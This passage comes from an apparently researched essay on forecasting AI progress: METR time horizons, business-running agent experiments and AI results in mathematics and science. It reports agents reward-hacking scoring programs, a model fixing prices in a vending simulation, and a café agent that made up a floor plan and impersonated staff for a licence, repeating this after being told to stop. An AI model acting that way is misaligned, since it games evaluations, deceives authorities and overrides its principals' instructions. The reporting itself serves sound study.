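- If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, all the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.
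- Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would make tasks longer and raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The last result is reassuring for forecasters, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the estimated doubling time would be too long.

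A more basic objection is that human time may not measure difficulty for a machine at all. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an early critique on Gary Marcus's blog, calls this premise flawed. It mocks forecasts drawn from the chart by recalling that language models had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", which takes a person seconds. Within METR's tasks, the premise holds reasonably well on average. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explains about 83% of the variation in models' average success. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that difficulty for AI systems rises much less between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks than between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks, though both are about tenfold increases in human time.

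The kink does not explain why the trend became steeper, because models crossed the easier stretch slowly. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew from 3.5 to 40 minutes in 21 months, doubling every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling every three and a half months.

### Few long tasks, and agents that cheat

The curve for the newest models depends on a handful of tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the four-month doubling rate, starting from 66 hours would put a one-month horizon in July 2026, and starting from 5.3 hours would put it in October 2027. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because researchers had guessed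 the human times more often for the longest tasks than for shorter ones.

Kwa and colleagues explain that the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon because, if METR happens to choose easy tasks, all the models look better together and the slope hardly changes. This argument is weaker for the longest tasks. Only the newest models succeed on them, so an error in those tasks shifts only the end of the line. A forecaster should therefore extrapolate from the fitted line, although the table above starts from Opus 4.6 for simplicity.

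Agents also sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR has to decide whether to count such an attempt as a success, count it as a failure or exclude it. If an agent passes 10 of 20 attempts at sixteen-hour tasks but cheats in 4 of those passes, its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as success, 30% if it counts as failure and 38% if those attempts are excluded. On a curve where the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, the corresponding horizons are 16 hours, about 7 hours and about 10 hours. In June 2026, the measured horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how METR scored cheating, and METR described its figures for the model as not robust.

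### Whether the line bends upward

Some forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the one before. One reason is that doubling the length of a task may require fewer new skills as tasks get longer. Somebody who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year project, but somebody who can concentrate for a minute may not manage two hours. Kwa and colleagues also note that an AI able to do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so a trend that ends at human-level ability must become faster than exponential at some point, though not necessarily soon.

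The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 look like such a bend, but they fit another explanation equally well. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and developers then trained agents much more heavily on tasks with checkable answers. This could have moved the horizon from one steady exponential to a faster one, or given it a temporary push that fades as the training becomes too expensive to keep expanding at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 and said they had little confidence in the trend for those years alone. They said agent training and AI's own contribution to research could speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it.

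There is some evidence that progress is still accelerating. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated in late 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only one company, and part of the speedup may have come from catching up with rivals.

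### From a horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project uses the horizon to forecast when AI will reach its automated coder milestone. Its forecasters have called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. In outline, the model works as follows:

1. Start from the present horizon and its recent doubling time, and estimate how much growth in effective compute each doubling has needed.
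2. Choose the horizon at which AI would count as an automated coder.
3. Count the doublings in between, and allow each to need somewhat less or more growth in effective compute than the last.
4. Project effective compute forward, including the contribution of AI to research, and find the year in which it reaches the total.

The second and third steps rely on judgement, and they matter a great deal. Take a required horizon of one working year, 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. If every doubling takes four months, AI reaches it in July 2028. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is

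4 × (1 − 0.9^7.4) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 21.6 months

which leads to about December 2027. The same formula has a limit. All the doublings together, however many there are, take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. The starting point also matters less. If the true horizon in February 2026 had been 1 hour instead of 12, the steady exponential would reach a working year 14 months later, and the shrinking one less than 6 months later.

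This was the main criticism of the model's first version, which supported *AI 2027*, the project's 2025 scenario of rapid progress. The blogger titotal argued that year that the assumption of shrinking doubling times largely determined the result, regardless of what METR had measured, and that the project had given little justification for it. The objection is sound, because even if the curve must bend at some point, that doesn't establish whether each doubling should take 10% less time, 3% less or the same, and a few years of noisy data cannot settle it. The current version ties the horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar, which is an improvement because the forecast now slows down if spending on computers does. It still requires a guess about how quickly later doublings become easier.

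Naam criticises the other judgement, which links a horizon on METR's tasks to ability in an AI company. He estimates that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observes at 80% success, and 41 times longer than Google's. The first *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high by the same comparison. He credits its forecasters with expecting some gap between METR's times and real ones, which is why they set the required horizon far above the length of a typical programming task.

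If the gap between the horizon METR measures and the horizon on real work is constant, a forecast can allow for it with a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate, and a factor of 100 is about 27 months. A growing gap would be much more serious, because the horizon on real work would be doubling more slowly than the one METR measures, and no fixed delay could correct for that. Naam thinks the gap is growing, based on OpenAI's figures at 80% success from June to October 2026. Five months of data from one company are too few to establish this, but they are a reason to forecast the automated coder later than METR's trend alone would suggest.

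## Well-specified tasks and open-ended work

A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can check quickly, such as fixing a fault in a program or proving a given theorem. A program scores METR's tasks, so the instructions must define success clearly enough for a program to check. Scientists and managers do much of their work without such a check. In open-ended work, such as deciding which disease a laboratory should study or running a company, the worker must partly choose the goal, and whether the work succeeded becomes clear only late or remains in dispute. Most jobs include both kinds of work. An accountant's sums are well specified, but deciding which problems to raise with a client is open-ended.

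### Why training favours quick checks

Developers improve their models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour behind the successful attempts more likely. This works best when a program can do the scoring, for instance by running the model's code to see whether it works. Wiblin reports that METR and others have found that the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest is feedback, meaning how often and how clearly a learner finds out whether it is succeeding.

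Suppose a model needs 100,000 attempts to learn a skill. If the skill is a kind of programming that takes ten minutes per attempt, 1,000 copies working at once will finish in about 17 hours. If the skill is running a café for a year, the developer needs 100,000 café-years of experience. Even then, the developer could not tell from a year's profit which of the manager's thousands of decisions had earned it. A simulated café would provide the attempts cheaply, but the model would learn to sell to simulated customers, who may not behave like real ones.

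Developers have other reasons to concentrate on programming. Wiblin points out that programmers are expensive, which creates a large market for AI that can do their work, and that AI companies badly want to automate their own research. AI's lead in programming therefore comes partly from the effort companies put into it, and AI might improve faster at open-ended work if companies put as much effort into that.

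### The argument that the trends overstate progress

Sceptics of short timelines use this difference to argue that AI is further from human-level science than the trends suggest. The argument has four premises:

1. Current training improves AI fastest on tasks with quick, automatic checks.
2. The trends that forecasters extrapolate, such as METR's time horizons, come mostly from tasks of that kind.
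3. Science and management consist largely of work that nobody can check that way.
4. Skill at checkable tasks carries over only weakly to other work.

The first two premises are well supported. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls present abilities "jagged". Leading systems write code and answer expert-level mathematics questions, yet have trouble recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. The third premise is truer of some sciences than others. The fourth is the most disputed. The argument fails without it, because a model could then learn good judgement from programming and apply it anywhere.

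The premises do not establish whether ability on open-ended work lags ability on well-specified tasks by a constant interval, which a forecaster could account for by adding a fixed delay, or is falling further behind.

### Office work, with and without the context

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 to test AI on office work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, from estate agents to financial advisers, wrote computer-based tasks like those in their jobs. Graders compared a model's answer with a professional's. At first the best models won about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, when the model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, graders preferred the human answer less than 5% of the time.

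People did the grading at first, but AI systems graded the later models, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's criticism that human experts agreed with one another on only 71% of a sample of comparisons. If every expert picks the better answer equally often, 71% agreement means that each is right about 82% of the time. The human answer would then win about 18% of comparisons even against a model whose answers were always better. A figure below 5% therefore suggests that the AI graders judge differently from people, unless experts agree more often when one answer is far better. Still, Wiblin notes that less than a year earlier, AI graders also preferred the human answers, so the models have clearly improved.

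A more serious limitation is that each GDPval prompt supplies all the information the task requires. In a real office, finding that information is a large part of the job. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a harder test that places models in simulated workplaces across eleven fields and by default allows eight hours for each task. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. The best model passed 12% of the tasks overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

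GDPx tasks are also longer and harder than those in GDPval, so the missing context cannot explain the whole difference. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores by blocking work on biology and computer security. But the results fit the view that AI does office work much better after a person has gathered the material and stated the problem.

AA-Briefcase, released in mid-2026, covers month-long projects in areas such as product management and industry strategy. Models must sort through thousands of untidy files and satisfy people who want different things. Wiblin reports that Claude Fable 5 did best but completed everything in a project only about 3% of the time.

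An all-or-nothing score can make a model look further from success than it is. Suppose a project has 30 requirements and a model has an 89% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 30 about 3% of the time. If the chance rises to 98%, it will meet all of them about 55% of the time. A forecaster who saw only the overall score would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump. The strict score is still the right one for a client who needs the whole project done. The test is also too new to show a trend.

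### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, began with a simulation called Vending-Bench. According to The Decoder, the researchers wondered why nobody yet employed models as continuously working "digital employees" if they were so intelligent. They concluded from the first version of the benchmark that models could not stay coherent for long enough.

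The second version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. Each model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

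Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result.

A straight line through the record scores rises by $822 a month. At that rate, scores would rise from Astra's to the human estimate by mid-2031. If scores kept growing tenfold a year, as they did between mid-2025 and mid-2026, a model would reach the estimate in about seven months, by spring 2027. The straight line has fitted the records closely so far, which favours the later date, but the choice of curve changes the forecast by four years. The human estimate is based on what a good strategy would earn, which may differ from what people would earn if they played.

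The score also depends on how ruthless a model is. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a competitive version in which Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its rivals and steered them towards expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.8, behaved better and earned less. A developer who makes a model more honest could therefore appear to have made it a worse manager.

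Vending-Bench is also less open-ended than it looks. The model has to find its own way to make money, but success is precisely defined. The best strategy is peculiar to the simulation. Wiblin says it involves bargaining suppliers' prices down to almost nothing and selling only items with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of crisps. He adds that any sensible human player would work out how to maximise profit, which the models fail to do.

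### Real shops and real customers

The AI Village, a project that has run for one to two years, gives groups of models real-world goals. The models have raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, sold about $200 of merchandise, and recruited 39 participants for an experiment they designed. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing and needed people to step in. Newer ones do better but, according to Wiblin, spend too much time planning instead of acting. The project has changed its models, goals and software along the way, so its results cannot show a trend.

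Andon Labs went further and gave AI managers two real businesses to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes the first, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna, an agent built on Claude, received $100,000, a credit card and authority over two human employees. The founders wanted to learn where AI management fails and did not plan to open a chain of shops.

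After about three months, the shop's balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000. Rent would account for about $22,500 of that, or three quarters. Luna handled daily operations adequately but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. It ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and decided to sell the spare ones. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after people had reminded it of an attendance policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a local news report from September, has a headline describing a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

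The other business is a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. It hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and dealt with Swedish officials. It also made up the café's floor plan for an outdoor seating application, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to seek an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and it bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them.

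PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an encouraging account of the café's first two weeks. After two months, the café had sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. The early sales were real but were a poor guide to how the business was doing. Late feedback creates this problem for both people and AI training.

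Neither business shows that a person would have done better, because many new cafés fail and Andon Labs has not run a matching shop with a human manager and the same rent. The experiments show more about the kinds of mistakes AI managers make than about how far they are from human performance.

In late 2026 Andon Labs also let the models choose their own businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 online companies, five each from Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each began with $1,000, a bank account, a website and no human help. All 15 lost money. Claude's companies made 11 of the 12 sales and lost $203 each on average, while Gemini's made one sale and lost about $256 each.

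Astra's companies sold nothing and came first, with an average loss of $89. 新智元 reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. Seventy-seven hours is too short to judge a business, and scoring so short a contest on profit rewards caution. But this was the only one of these tests in which the models had to choose what to work on, which is also a scientist's first task.

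### Whether skill carries over

Optimists can fairly reply that AI is getting better at open-ended work too. The vending machine scores rose about tenfold in a year, and the agents in the AI Village now complete small projects that earlier agents could not. Wiblin's one reason in 2026 for expecting advanced AI later is the business experiments, but he also sees clear improvement in the models' planning.

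Another reply is that training on checkable tasks teaches skills that are useful elsewhere. One plausible example is making fewer mistakes per step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and one that is right 99.9% of the time will do so 90% of the time. That improvement should help a model manage a café as much as it helps it write code. It may also explain why the best models on Vending-Bench 2 now work steadily throughout the simulated year, whereas models tested on the first version had poor coherence.

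Judgement about what matters seems to transfer less well. Luna neglected strategy, the vending machine models did not analyse the game they were playing, and the AI Village agents misjudged how long to plan. The evidence is limited to a few projects whose models changed. Wiblin thinks AI companies may have measured transfer in their own experiments, but he has found no published results.

The third reply is that people can divide a long project into short, well-specified tasks, as managers already do for their staff, and an AI that completes every task would finish the project. But deciding what the tasks are is often the open-ended part. If people keep that job, the time they spend on it limits the overall speed-up (Amdahl's law), and AI would still fall short of human-level science because people would be choosing the questions.

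### A test that would show whether the gap is closing

Wiblin considers whether AI is improving faster on tidy tasks or messy ones to be one of the most important questions in forecasting, and says no existing test can answer it. The tests report results in different units, so a rise from $10,000 to $15,000 in a simulated bank account can't be compared with two doublings of METR's time horizon. GDPval also changed its graders, the AI Village changed its tasks, and the real businesses have no human comparison.

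A better test would use pairs of tasks that differ only in how well specified they are. Researchers could prepare two versions of a completed project. In the first, the worker gets a clear brief, the relevant files and an automatic check. In the second, the worker gets only the general aim and the full, untidy records, and a panel of experts judges the result without knowing whether a person or an AI produced it. Skilled people would work on both kinds of task, but no one would do both versions of the same project. Their working times would put the two sets of tasks on a common scale, so researchers could estimate a time horizon for each set.

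The table below shows two invented outcomes for a model that starts with a horizon of 4 hours on well-specified tasks and 1 hour on open-ended ones.

| | Well-specified, a year later | Open-ended, a year later | Further wait for a one-month open-ended horizon at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 32 hours | 8 hours | About 18 months |
| Widening gap | 32 hours | 2 hours | About 6 years |

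METR's present chart would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give old and new models the same tasks and have the same panel judge all the answers, because a change in the graders could look like progress. They would also need many projects, because experts often disagree. The main obstacle is cost, since skilled people would have to spend weeks on each long task. Even this test could not settle whether a research question was well chosen, because a panel can only guess what will matter in ten years.

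### Where the stages of science fall

The six stages of scientific work differ in how soon anyone can check the results. The same stage can also take much longer to check in some fields than in others, with mathematics near the fast extreme and medicine near the slow one.

| Stage | Check in mathematics | Check in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Years, and experts may disagree | Years, and experts may disagree |
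| Forming a hypothesis or method | Quick, once someone finds a proof or counterexample | Often years, after trials on patients |
| Designing and running the test | Software can check each step of a formal proof | Experts can review the design, but the trial takes time |
| Analysing the results | Usually part of the proof | Software can check the sums, but not the choice of method |
| Judging the result | Quick for correctness, slow for importance | Slow for both |
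| Communicating it | Readers can judge clarity in hours | Readers can judge clarity in hours |

Proving a stated theorem is therefore close to fully specified, while choosing a research question is open-ended in every field. Wiblin assumes that AI will become superhuman at mathematics and pays more attention to whether it can run a café. For the same reason, AI's success in mathematics is not strong evidence that it will succeed in medicine. AI research falls in between. Many of its experiments are programs that return a score within hours or days, but a researcher may need months to learn whether a new direction was worth following.

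Anthropic has tested its Mythos model on choosing directions in AI research. The model suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where Anthropic's researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. If those rates held for all decisions, the model would beat the researchers more than half the time only if they went wrong in over two thirds of cases. The judges were also AI systems, and they could see how each direction had turned out. The test still comes closer to measuring the first stage of science than any of the business experiments. Repeating it with each new model, on a fair sample of decisions, would show whether models are getting better at choosing research directions.

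## What AI systems have done in scientific research

AI systems have worked on real research questions as well as simulated open-ended tasks such as running a shop. Most of the evidence on their research comes from mathematics, less comes from laboratory science, and the least concerns choosing what to study.

### The unit-distance conjecture

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. Erdős showed that a square grid does slightly better, giving about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The addition to the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement. The model constructed arrangements for which the exponent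 stays a fixed amount above 1.

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the fixed amount as about 6 × 10^-38. At that rate, n would need about 5 × 10^36 digits before there were twice as many unit distances as points. The conjecture ruled out any fixed amount, however small, so this refutes it.

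Erdős's grid can be treated as the number system a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In that system, a number with many suitable prime factors produces many pairs of points at the same distance. Erdős used more and more primes within this one system, while the model kept a fixed set of primes and moved through an endless series of larger number systems, which earlier mathematicians had already proved to exist.

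Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, says people had missed this because a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant part of number theory. Will Sawin adds that the most natural first attempt, picking a larger number system and letting the set of points grow, is discouraging because it gives exactly Erdős's old bound for any choice of system. Jacob Tsimerman had thought of using a series of growing systems but found the idea too intimidating to pursue. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if it had looked for one, but that such a group had no particular reason to look.

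Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. But he was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, since he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit-distance result, one hint would be to look for a counterexample, and another would be to try a series of ever larger number systems. He guesses that the 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture, which brought unexpected tools into geometry, would need a much longer set.

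*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system, which ran many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the copies reportedly produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. This suggests that the ability was not limited to one company's model, but the account comes from the system's own developers, who chose the problem after OpenAI had shown that the conjecture was false.

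### How often AI solves open problems

A single success doesn't show how many attempts failed, and it can be less original than it first appears. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

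In August 2026, OpenAI published ten more results, produced by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Bloom rated these above the unit-distance result. But according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, two of the most exciting used recent ideas without properly crediting them. One, a proof about packing balls in very high dimensions, relied on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. The other, in group theory, combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI said it would update the paper in line with academic practice.

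To measure a success rate, researchers need to choose the problems beforehand and report every attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom did this in *FrontierMath Erdős* for 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. From 652 open problems on his website, Bloom chose those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check.

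GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, including one that Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem". That problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two groups add up to the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

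The 3% rate probably understates the models' mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Models also succeed much more often on easier problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test called First Proof, whose problems came from mathematicians' unpublished work and already had short proofs. Four systems took part in its second round, and referees who did not know which system had written which solution passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems.

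On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, grouped into 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises the claims. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It claims full solutions in 63% of the 372 cases, or about 234, and solutions to special cases in another 27%. The claimed solutions include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

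| Test | Problems attempted | Solved | Who or what checked the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second round | 10 | 7, by at least one of four systems | Expert referees |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts by Astra | 68 | 5 | Lean |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | About 234 claimed | Lean for 42% of the 372 results |

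Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem it proves is the one mathematicians wanted. Bloom reviewed the Lean versions of conjectures that Epoch's software had translated. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statements matched the original problems.

Outsiders have checked only part of the release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error in one of them. It corrected 14 others. Withdrawals and corrections therefore affect 2.4% of the manuscripts, but so soon after publication that figure is a poor guide to how many errors remain. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds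 of Breakthroughs* notes that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings.

There is better evidence for the Erdős problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard before the benchmark. Even if a few of the 17 solutions turn out to be flawed, the number of hard problems AI has solved increased severalfold in about two months.

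### Hypotheses and experiments outside mathematics

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, and it can be hard to trace where an idea came from. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the case shows that Claude can help with research already under way, but not that it formed the hypothesis itself. An idea that came from a conversation is harder to trace than one from an uncredited paper, because people outside the conversation can't search for what a scientist told a model.

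In 2025 several groups built AI systems to carry a study from hypothesis to written paper. The systems worked on AI research, where they could run their own experiments on a computer. The AI Scientist-v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

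Acceptance by peer reviewers is weak evidence of a paper's quality. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers also often disagree. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. If the review had been repeated, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected.

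The best test of whether AI helps with physical experiments was a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These percentages match 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the trial was probably too small to detect even a doubling of the success rate. It used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has tested the much stronger models of 2026. The result is reason to doubt that the earlier models made laboratory work easy for novices, but it is weak evidence about what current systems could do with trained technicians.

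### Whole studies

Kirgis and colleagues devised a more demanding test for AI research, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each question to an AI agent. The agents could not look up the findings because they were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

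One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble its training data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate computing budget, and open access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered the engineering question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. The authors also found a few of the minor results interesting.

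Both papers failed. The authors gave one of them 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. The main problem was judgement:

- The agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave them up within ten hours.
- The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.
- Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they knew that their papers fell short of their own standard.
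- When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design.

The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing software never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews to train agents, but warn that they can't tell whether the software recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. To find out, researchers would have to test it on good papers too.

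Two studies are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have favoured their own way of answering the question. But the faults were objective. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed tests. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, to see whether the failures persist.

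### Predicting where a field is heading

Scientists choosing a research question have to predict what will work. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether models can make such predictions. Their benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines. The main results are for advances that became public after a model's training data ended.

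| Task | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the mechanism behind an advance from several options | 79.2% | 25% by guessing |
| Say whether a described advance will happen by a given date | 49.1% | 50% by guessing, 57% by always answering no |
| Propose a method that would achieve the advance | 5.0 out of 10 | |
| Predict when the advance will appear | 9.5 months too late on average | |

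In one example, GPT-5.4 predicted that a result in mice about painkillers that act on a particular brain receptor would not appear by December 2025, and gave November 2029 as its likely date. The result appeared in December 2025. When Wu and colleagues altered the description to make it false, the model predicted that the false version would come true.

The late dates are weaker evidence than they look, because every advance in the benchmark had happened by March 2026, so a sensible forecaster who allowed for long delays would also have been too late on average. The yes-or-no questions may depend on very specific details as much as on foresight, since GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on advances that were public before its training data ended. Scientists might not do much better. Still, the gap between recognising a plausible mechanism and predicting what will happen is consistent with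 the shadow evaluations, where the agents had reasonable ideas but poor judgement about which to pursue.

### The evidence by stage

The table includes Anthropic's test of Mythos on research directions.

| Stage | Best evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Mythos usually improved on choices that researchers regretted, but seldom on those they thought good | Whether AI can find a new question that experts think worth pursuing |
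| Forming a hypothesis or method | The unit-distance construction | Whether AI can form a successful laboratory hypothesis without unpublished human findings |
| Designing and running the test | Agents ran hundreds of computer experiments unaided, though the designs were poor | Whether AI can direct technicians through a long laboratory project |
| Analysing the results | An agent found a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its finding | How often AI reaches sound conclusions from messy laboratory data |
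| Judging the result | Lean confirms that proofs are valid, and AI reviewers found many of the experts' criticisms | Whether AI reviewers can recognise good and important work |
| Communicating it | An AI-written paper passed review at a workshop | Whether AI can reliably explain a new result clearly to specialists |

### The argument that human-level science is plausible soon

These results support an argument with three premises:

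1. Science consists of kinds of task, such as the six stages above.
2. AI already does each kind at human level, or will soon do so if present trends continue.
3. A system that can do each kind of task can do science.

The conclusion is that human-level science is plausible within a few years. Someone can accept this and still think it less likely than not.

The premise that science consists of tasks is the easiest to defend, although some mathematicians would find it misleading. Daniel Litt, one of the nine who checked the unit-distance proof, writes that many in his field "work on *programs*, rather than *problems*". AI's best results have come from working through lists of problems that people had already posed, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. A decades-long programme can still count as a task, but it is much harder to show that AI can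 do it.

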